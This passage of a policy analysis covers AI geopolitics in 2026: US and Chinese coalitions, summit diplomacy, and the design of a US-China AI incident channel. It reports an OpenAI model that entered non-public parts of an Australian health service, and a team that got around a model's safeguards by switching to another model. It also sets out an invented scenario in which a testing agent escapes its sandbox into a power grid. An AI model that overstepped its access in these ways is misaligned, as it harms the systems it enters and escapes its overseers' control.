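Pax Silica has attracted little public money. In August the State Department said it planned, with Congress, to spend $50 million on a platform that certifies where AI goods come from, to speed their movement between members. Panama's ports and customs service will try it first, according to Sputnik's *美国务院：美国启动加快AI产品供应的计划* (2026), a Russian state media report that quotes the department. The platform appears to be the "Pax Pass" that Helberg announced in June (The National, 2026). The chips in the Qatar deal are worth tens of billions of dollars, so partners stand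 to gain far more from permission to buy than from American aid.

### What China offers

A government that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own servers, adapt it to its own languages and keep using it regardless of what Beijing or the developer later decides. At a UN meeting on AI in July 2026, China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

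Open models can also be used for work that closed ones block. Clément Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that safeguards had stopped his team from using American models against a cyberattack. The team used a Chinese open model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Free models still need AI chips to run on, and China exports very few. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. The project would have had 1% as many chips as Washington has since agreed to authorise for Qatar. Until Huawei can meet demand inside China, most countries that run a large Chinese model will probably do so on American chips.

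Chinese companies have more to sell in the infrastructure around AI chips than in the chips themselves. Huawei has built mobile networks in much of Africa, and both Huawei and Alibaba sell cloud services in South-East Asia and the Middle East. According to *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026), the Chinese government also plans AI cooperation centres in several regions, wider access to its weather-warning system, Mazu, and 5,000 training places over five years. If China divided those places equally among the other members of its new AI organisation, each country could send about 27 people a year.

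That body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports that the conference that month produced AI partnerships with 28 nations. These partners are most likely the 28 countries that signed alongside China, not parties to additional bilateral deals.

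More countries have joined since. Fudan University lists seven that signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, and Xinhua put the total at 38 in November. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first member to do so. The country's foreign ministry still speaks of getting the organisation running. The ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives a headquarters city and broad aims, such as safe and fair development, but no budget or voting rules.

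Members join for different reasons. Indonesia hopes for technology transfer, while Russia wants to promote its language models abroad. Only four of the original 29 (China, Malaysia, Brazil and Russia) appear in the top 30 of the Global AI Index that Starr cites, so most are likely to receive more help than they give. In return, China gains support for its complaints about American restrictions. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

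### The 2020 plan for an alliance of democracies

Some American researchers had hoped that countries would choose AI partners with similar political systems. In the CSET report *Agile Alliances*, Imbrie, Fedasiuk, Aiken and colleagues (2020) proposed that the United States cooperate with other democracies, in groups that could vary by task. Members would protect themselves by controlling transfers of sensitive technology and screening foreign investment. They would also share non-sensitive data and research, and promote democratic values through technical standards and help for other countries.

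Governments cooperated much more on restricting technology exports than on sharing data and compute. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, after talks with Washington. Fourteen countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, and a network of government AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, but neither created a pool of data or compute that could rival a large company's. The United States, Britain and the EU also signed a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights in September 2024.

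Pax Silica appears to select partners for what they can contribute to AI rather than for being democracies. Its members include Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, none of which is a democracy, while three democracies, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, joined China's organisation. A consultant told Fortune (2025) that the first members were countries able to "anchor long-term control, governance, and security" over AI. The Gulf states have capital and energy, and Kazakhstan has minerals.

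This is a sensible way to secure supplies, but it gives up part of the 2020 plan's purpose. For example, a coalition that includes authoritarian governments is unlikely to agree on limits to AI surveillance. The coalition also did not unite the democracies at first, because the EU stayed out. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* describes the EU's absence as a sign of the rift between Europe and Trump's Washington.

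### Rivalry at the United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, in March, concerned trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and the Chinese one, in July, concerned help for countries that lack AI expertise. Neither was binding, so both governments could claim leadership while giving up little.

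This agreement did not last. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, along with a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it. When members voted on the experts in February 2026, 117 countries approved them and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the UN's role in AI an overreach. Most of its allies did not share this objection, and allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

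The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. At the meeting, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China promoted its open models. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

China has found it easy to sound more cooperative. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the scientific panel, told the Security Council that AI must remain under human control, and Xi used nearly the same words beside Trump at the White House a day later. Roytburg notes that this lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. It also requires very little of Beijing, because the panel can publish assessments but cannot inspect Chinese laboratories.

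### The AI summits

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England. The rivals' signatures have varied from one to the next.

| Summit | United States | China | Main subject of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Serious harm from the most advanced models |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Signed | Did not sign | Safety testing and thresholds for severe risk |
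| Paris, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI |

Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. That refusal is hard to attribute to the contest with China, since France, Germany and Japan signed.

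The United States and China both signed the New Delhi text, partly because it contained no concrete commitments. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. India, the host, secured China's signature on the text and joined Pax Silica, an American supply-chain group, the same week.

### Joining one side

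A state that commits to one power hopes for better access to technology. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sold its stakes in Chinese firms and began removing Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The Emirates has since obtained large American chip deals, but it has lost an alternative supplier and some of its bargaining power.

Singapore gained less from siding with the United States. Although it was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica, it is among the five countries for which the November chip rule requires licences because of the risk of diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) treats Singapore the same as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all founding members of WAICO, and Thailand, which was in neither group in July. The United States evidently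 gave more weight to chip-smuggling routes than to which declaration a government had signed.

Because the rule exempts American-owned buyers, American cloud companies can expand in these countries more easily than local companies can. A government that wants compute quickly therefore has a reason to invite an American operator, but doing so gives the government less control over the machines in its territory.

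### Dealing with both: Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO within three weeks. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration and the AI Opportunity text in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). On 16 July he was in Shanghai for the signing of the WAICO agreement. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) describes maps of a "new Cold War" over AI that were circulating online by August. The maps showed Pax Silica countries in blue and WAICO countries in red, with Kazakhstan the only country in both groups.

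Kazakhstan wants chips from the United States. It is planning a $10 billion data centre project in Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, with 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Prime Minister's office quotes Madiyev's estimate that the project will earn at least $3 billion a year from exports. At $3 billion a year, revenue would take more than three years to match the investment, even before the costs of power and staff, and AI chips become outdated quickly.

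From the Chinese side, Kazakhstan gets a place in an organisation where it can help write the rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, according to Akorda, the presidential office. Membership is also a courtesy to China, a powerful neighbour and major trading partner. The Times of Central Asia describes the double membership as part of Kazakhstan's long-standing "multi-vector" foreign policy of keeping practical relations with competing powers without aligning exclusively with any of them.

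The arrangement depends on both powers tolerating it. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning partners that participation in Pax Silica could be incompatible with membership of competing initiatives. The department has not publicly adopted that position. Serbia, another founding member of WAICO, signed its own joint statement on AI with the United States at the General Assembly session that opened in September, which suggests Washington was not enforcing such a rule.

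If the United States demanded that Kazakhstan choose between it and China, Kazakhstan would be in a weak position. Kazakh buyers have needed American licences for advanced chips since 2023, so Washington could stop the Ekibastuz data centre project by refusing those licences, and WAICO has no comparable chips to offer. But an ultimatum would also hurt Washington, which wants Kazakhstan's minerals, and could push Kazakhstan closer to China. Kazakhstan therefore has real independence while both powers see a benefit in courting it, but it will have less once the data centre is half built and waiting for chips.

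Malaysia shows how expensive that dependence can become. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026), and is a founding member of WAICO. In mid-November, as investigators looked into smuggling and companies waited for new American rules, banking executives said about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

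After the US chip rules were issued, Malaysia told its data centres to comply. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then told parliament that officials had no proper records of who was buying the chips, and asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia is trying to enforce US law without US data on the importers, and Washington has threatened to impose import restrictions and harsher chip rules on states that tolerate evasion.

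### Building at home

The EU is spending the most to become independent of both powers. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said on 13 November that Europe was planning seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). She said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty needed at least €500 billion. At the cost per chip that Kazakhstan expects, €30 billion would pay for a little over 300,000 chips, about as many as Washington has agreed to authorise for Qatar.

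The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, EUbusiness (2026) reports in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth*. This target is very ambitious if it covers only European-owned capacity, since Deloitte forecasts that all companies outside the United States and China will together have only about 20% in 2030. It would be easier to reach if American-owned data centres in Europe counted, but a foreign government could still give orders to their owners.

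Gigafactories full of Nvidia chips would also depend on American licences for spare parts and next-generation chips. Europe would control who uses the machines and which models run on them, but not the supply of hardware. Perhaps for this reason, the EU has looked beyond its own projects and signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the initiative as an opportunity for European business.

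India has made a similar choice with less money. It is in Pax Silica and has stayed out of WAICO, whose founders include its two main rivals, China and Pakistan. Its government rents about 38,000 chips to researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour, and Indian companies train models for the country's many languages. These models give India an alternative if a foreign company withdraws its own, but they do not reduce its need for foreign chips. The 38,000 chips are also a small number by the standards of the leading laboratories.

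Kurbalija recommends a cheaper kind of independence, in which institutions run small models on their own servers. He calls this "technically feasible, financially affordable, and ethically desirable", according to Digital Watch. He also suggests that developing countries could benefit from adopting AI more slowly and protecting their own knowledge first. A foreign ministry can already summarise cables on its own servers with an open model and a few older chips, and nobody can switch the system off from abroad.

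The advice is less useful for cyber defence or scientific research, where the strongest models have a large advantage. A country that waits also risks losing its skilled engineers to places with more compute. For most smaller states, the reasonable version of Kurbalija's plan is to keep sensitive and routine work on local systems, rent stronger models for the rest, and accept the risk of losing access to them.

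### Acting together

Individually weak states can bargain as a group if they jointly control something the major powers need. The best example is Europe's ASML, the only company that makes the machines required for the most advanced chips. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy reduces its bargaining power. If EU members decided on ASML's exports together, they could ask for secure access to American chips in return. But the Dutch government would have to give up some control over the country's most valuable company, and Washington could retaliate by restricting the parts that ASML buys from American suppliers.

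South-East Asia would find this harder. Seven of its eleven countries have signed up to WAICO, while Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica. Indonesia's economy minister, Airlangga Hartarto, says the two initiatives are "not necessarily at odds". Countries in each group have an interest in clearer American chip rules, but they compete for the same data centres, so each could gain if investors left a neighbour.

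Britain is trying to get states to agree on rules for AI. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on a proposed "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

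The G20 is a better forum for this than a club of allies in one respect, because it includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU. But it works by consensus, so the most reluctant member has a great deal of power over the text. Human control should be the easiest part to agree on, since Xi already speaks of it. Independent checks will be much harder, because they could expose what American and Chinese companies are building, and Trump has rejected international control of AI.

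Burnham could respond by dropping the checks, much as the New Delhi hosts avoided concrete commitments, or by starting with the governments willing to accept them. A smaller group could agree to buy AI only from companies that allow independent testing. As customers, its members would have some influence over American and Chinese developers even if neither government signed, but they might have to wait longer for the newest models or do without them.

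## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI so far, and any G20 text on AI will need the consent of both. In matching written statements, they have said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that they will hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Officials have described further understandings in speeches and interviews, but either government could more easily deny or reinterpret those understandings.

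In the table below, a dash means that no such statement is publicly known.

| Meeting | Written by both sides | Written by one side | Said in speeches or to reporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | – | Separate summaries with different complaints | – |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | – | – |
| Beijing, May 2026 | – | China: the governments will hold a dialogue on AI | US: "guardrails", and keeping models from non-state actors |
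| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | US: both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | China: guard together against misuse |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | – | China: AI should stay under human control | US: no autonomous AI in major military actions |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship,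 much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

Each government published its own summary. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that in August, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed to arrange a second round of talks.

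Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders signed nothing, but the two governments' accounts of the statement match. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which looks ahead to the talks of 2026, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The statement is more notable because China had suspended official nuclear arms control talks four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan.

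The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country may still let software detect missiles, pick targets or advise the president. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a full ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two sides should look for red lines they can both accept. The United States had already adopted human control as policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing in Lima. China gave up little, as far as outsiders can tell, but it had not stated this position publicly before.

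The second round of talks never took place. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the dialogue as effectively stalled after Trump returned to office in early 2025. One person quoted in the newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found little interest.

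### Beijing, May 2026

The same report attributes the change of mind to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose abilities alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing that spring. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the main American voice on the talks, referred to "a step change in the power of one large language model" shortly before Trump travelled to Beijing.

Trump and Xi met there from 13 to 15 May. Bessent told CNBC during the visit that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump told reporters on the way home that the leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Four days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in response to a question that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China,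 U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The statement did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

Bessent's choice to focus on non-state actors made agreement easier, because neither government had to limit its own behaviour. But a serious effort to keep strong models away from criminals would burden China more, because Beijing would probably have to restrict its open-weight models, one of its most successful exports.

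### Washington, September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again, alongside trade, in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit. They talked about sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had expected the first meeting to produce only "some basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model". Neither government has published a definition of a frontier AI model.

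After the summit of 23–25 September, each government issued its own list of results. The White House published its fact sheet late on the last evening, and Beijing published its list the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from each.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
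| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, but "related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. Both refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments count the New York talks as the first. Both describe the channel as something the two countries have agreed to establish, not as something already open.

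The two sides differ most visibly on what to call the technology. The White House said both had agreed to say "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Beijing kept writing "AI". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the U.S. formulation" (*Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). This wording let Trump claim agreement without committing China to his term.

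The difference in names has no practical effect as long as both refer to the same technology. It could matter in a dispute. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that an ordinary model is not "SI". A shared definition of an incident would rule out that argument, whichever name the two governments use.

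*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight, between drug enforcement and the lease of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo, which gives a sense of how much weight the AI agreement carried. After the list, the ministry adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

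China does not want the bilateral talks to replace wider ones. Two days after publishing its list, the foreign ministry said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out a fuller agenda on 10 November in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary had mentioned neither topic.

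Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington restricted China's use of American chips abroad. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

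The military understanding comes from an interview that Bessent gave CNBC the next day, which AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He described it in three ways:

- People should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a person being involved.

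Taken literally, the version covering "any military decisions" would prohibit a drone from choosing its own target. The other two versions would allow that as long as the attack was not "major", a word Bessent did not define. Only those two fit existing American policy, since the Pentagon's directive permits weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). The Chinese account gave the more general aim of keeping AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, but neither Chinese nor American generals have a published text to follow.

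It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date, and there appear to have been no reports of a separate session by early December. They may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since they did not specify in their September texts who has to attend. That would satisfy the wording, but two presidents at a crowded summit are unlikely to have settled which incidents require an alert. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

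### What the incident channel needs

The channel is meant to keep a malfunction from being mistaken for an attack. Tsinghua CISS warns that other governments could easily take a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. Bessent said either side should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. The public texts leave nearly everything else open, including who would answer an alert.

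The two governments first need to define "incident" broadly enough to cover any failure that harms the other country or could look like an attack on it. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the harm would have been just as small, but Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence.

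Downloaded models complicate the definition. If a criminal in Brazil runs a Chinese model that breaks into an American bank, the Chinese government may not know about it. The duty to alert could fall on the country where the developer is based, the country where the computers are, or whichever government finds out first. The last rule is probably the fastest, but a government that reports an incident may be blamed for it.

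An alert threshold keeps minor incidents from flooding the channel. Suppose AI companies in one country record 2,000 failures a year, of which four could be mistaken for attacks. If their government reported every failure, the other government would receive more than five alerts a day, and only one in 500 would matter. If it reported only the most serious 1%, it would send 20 alerts a year. Even if that filter missed one of the four dangerous failures, about one alert in seven would matter, and people would keep reading them.

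The channel also needs named staff who are on duty around the clock and can reach both engineers and military commanders. Economic officials negotiated the channel, and Bessent's Treasury Department, which has led for the United States, does not run the country's cyber defences. Staffing was also a weakness in Geneva, where the delegations had different expertise, and that arrangement ended with the Biden administration. Career officials in a permanent office would be more likely to stay in place after an election.

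Each side should promise to acknowledge a message within a fixed time, such as 30 minutes. The acknowledgement only needs to confirm that someone has read the alert, so a duty officer can send it before superiors have agreed on a position.

Finally, both governments will want to protect secrets, since an alert may reveal what a model can do and a reply may reveal how the other side detects intruders. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests beginning with limited, non-sensitive technical information. A standard form with a few agreed fields would help, because an officer would not have to decide under pressure what to leave out.

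### An invented alert

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that searches for software flaws. The agent is meant to work inside a closed copy of a network, but a mistake in the test setup lets it into the computers of an electricity company in Guangdong. The following timetable uses Washington time, which is 13 hours behind Beijing.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 | Engineers in Guangdong notice an intruder and trace it to an American address |
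| 9:00 | The American company notices too and shuts down the agent, but a program it left on a rented server keeps running |
| 9:40 | The company calls the government's duty desk |
| 10:15 | The duty officer decides that the incident meets the threshold |
| 10:30 | The officer sends an alert with the addresses involved, and says the server will go offline at 11:30 |
| 11:00 | Beijing acknowledges the alert |
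| 11:30 | The traffic stops |
| 12:00 | Chinese officials meet to decide whether to retaliate |

The alert reaches Beijing 90 minutes after the American company discovered the problem and 90 minutes before the meeting. Officials there do not have to accept the American explanation on trust alone, because their own engineers saw the traffic stop at the time given in the message. That makes it reasonable to wait for a fuller explanation, though it doesn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, since a spy could also have switched off the server.

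The hardest question for the American officer is whether to describe the flaw that the agent used. A description would let the company in Guangdong repair its systems. But if American power stations run the same software, Chinese hackers could use the description to attack them before anyone has a fix. The two governments could agree in advance that a first alert contains only addresses and times, and that details of the flaw follow once the software's maker has a fix ready.

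The longest delay may come before either government knows about a failure. In the real Australian case, the government learned of the breach in September, about three months after it happened, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even a one-day delay would have made the invented alert useless. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules that require companies to report serious failures within minutes or hours.

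### The Moscow hotline and the rules at sea

The usual model for the channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach John F. Kennedy in full. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963. It originally used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders can read a written message carefully and are less likely to misunderstand it. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiver translated the message. Operators sent test messages around the clock, so both governments would have noticed a fault before they needed the link in a crisis.

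The hotline helped in a case much like an AI incident. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Moscow could have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders about the attack and why the aircraft were flying.

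A hotline only helps people explain events. The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement went further by changing how the American and Soviet navies behaved. Their ships had been harassing each other at close range, sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set up signals for announcing manoeuvres. Officers from both navies met every year to review recent incidents, even during the tense early 1980s.

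The AI channel resembles the hotline much more than the naval agreement. It does not stop either country's companies from testing a risky agent on a computer connected to the internet. The planned dialogue could become something like the navies' annual review if engineers used it to discuss past failures. But naval officers could see for themselves when a ship came too close, and both navies had similar ships to lose. American and Chinese engineers would be discussing their companies' competing products.

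### When China did not answer

The United States and China already have several ways to talk during a military crisis, and China has often declined to use them. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call.

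Beijing has also used talks as leverage. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled three sets of military meetings, including one on safety at sea. Most did not resume until after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. If China treats an AI dialogue as a sign of good relations, it may suspend that too when relations are bad and the dialogue is most needed.

China's silence on crisis lines has at least two explanations. Chinese officers may have no authority to say anything until the Communist Party's leaders have decided on a position. Chinese officials have also argued that the lines encourage the United States to take risks near China's coast. A fixed duty to acknowledge messages would help an officer who lacks authority, but it would do little if Beijing believed that fear of an accident kept American forces away.

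AI incidents may be easier in this respect. A runaway American agent in a Chinese power grid would be there by mistake and both governments would want it out, whereas the United States flies aircraft near Hainan on purpose and China wants them to leave. China would gain from answering quickly, particularly since it might need the same help when one of its own models fails. The record is still a good reason to test the channel every day, as Washington and Moscow did with theirs, so that an unanswered message stands out.

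### Why these matters?

One explanation for selective cooperation is that rivals agree where both would suffer without a deal, neither gives up much advantage, and each could notice if the other broke it. Some Chinese scholars give similar advice. *China US launch AI dialogue* quotes one who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends cooperating in narrow areas where "risks are clearly shared", including communication about incidents.

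The incident channel fits this explanation well. Both countries would suffer from a war that began with a malfunction, and they give up little by sending a warning. A government that hid a serious incident would also risk discovery, because the victim might trace the intrusion. The understandings on nuclear and military decisions fit less well, since neither government can inspect the other's command system. Older agreements vary even more in how well they fit the explanation.

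| Agreement | Harm shared? | Advantage given up | Could the other side notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval limits, 1922 | Yes | A great deal | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes | Little | Yes |
| US–China missile targeting, 1998 | Yes | Almost none | No |
| US–China commercial hacking, 2015 | Mostly American | Mostly Chinese | Sometimes |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Yes | Little | No |
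| AI incident channel, 2026 | Yes | Little | Often |

In 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to aim their strategic nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify that the other had complied, and crews could have re-aimed the missiles quickly. As with the Lima statement, the governments could make this promise without verification because they gave up almost nothing by making it. A state has less reason to break a promise when keeping it requires little sacrifice, so the other side can worry less about detecting a breach.

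Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan scrapped or cancelled dozens of warships. They could accept such a large sacrifice because the cuts were proportional, which limited any change in the balance between them, and because battleships are hard to hide. Rivals can therefore accept large limits if they can verify compliance and nobody falls far behind.

The 2015 agreement on hacking is the worst fit for the usual conditions for an agreement. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The harm was not equally shared, because American firms were the main victims, and China gave up more. China agreed after the United States threatened sanctions. Security companies saw fewer such thefts for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Pressure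 can produce an agreement without the usual conditions, though this one did not last very long.

A better version of the explanation would therefore be that rivals can make promises without checks when keeping them means giving up little, but need checks when it means giving up a lot. This also fits what the written texts of 2026 leave out. Chinese researchers and American officials both fear that AI could help small groups make biological weapons, and Tsinghua CISS argues that neither country would benefit from that. But limits on the models that could help such groups would heavily burden China's developers of open models and be hard to enforce, and neither government's September text contains any.

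The conditions do not explain the timing. A malfunction could have been mistaken for an attack in 2025 too, and a channel would have required just as little from either side, but the two governments were not talking. Since then, a powerful new model has alarmed officials, and both presidents have wanted results to announce at their summits. Trump could show that he was managing the danger without regulating American companies, while Xi could appear beside him as the leader of an equal power. With so few agreements to compare, it is hard to tell how much these political motives mattered relative to the shared risk.

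The Miami summit will be another small test of this explanation. If it is right, the two governments should easily name duty officers and agree on a response time, but find it much harder to exchange test results for unreleased models, because those results would reveal what each side can do. If they cannot even name the duty officers, political motives probably mattered more in September than the fear of an accident.

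## How can a state make its intentions about AI believable?

Suppose an American president tells Xi Jinping that the United States will never use AI to shut down China's power grid. Xi learns almost nothing, because a president who was planning the attack would say the same thing and give up nothing by saying it. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk". Cheap talk works when neither side gains by lying, as when two governments exchange telephone numbers for an incident channel, but it fails when a dishonest government would gain a great deal from the other side's trust.

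A state that cannot tell a peaceful AI programme from a hostile one has to prepare for the hostile one. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that this uncertainty leads militaries and companies to cut more corners on safety, because they fear that less careful competitors will overtake or exploit them.

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, proposes that states make their intentions believable through costly signals. The sender of such a signal suffers political, reputational or financial harm if it backs down. Some of the brief's own examples do not fit this definition, because the sender suffers just as much harm if it keeps its word.

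### Four kinds of costly signal

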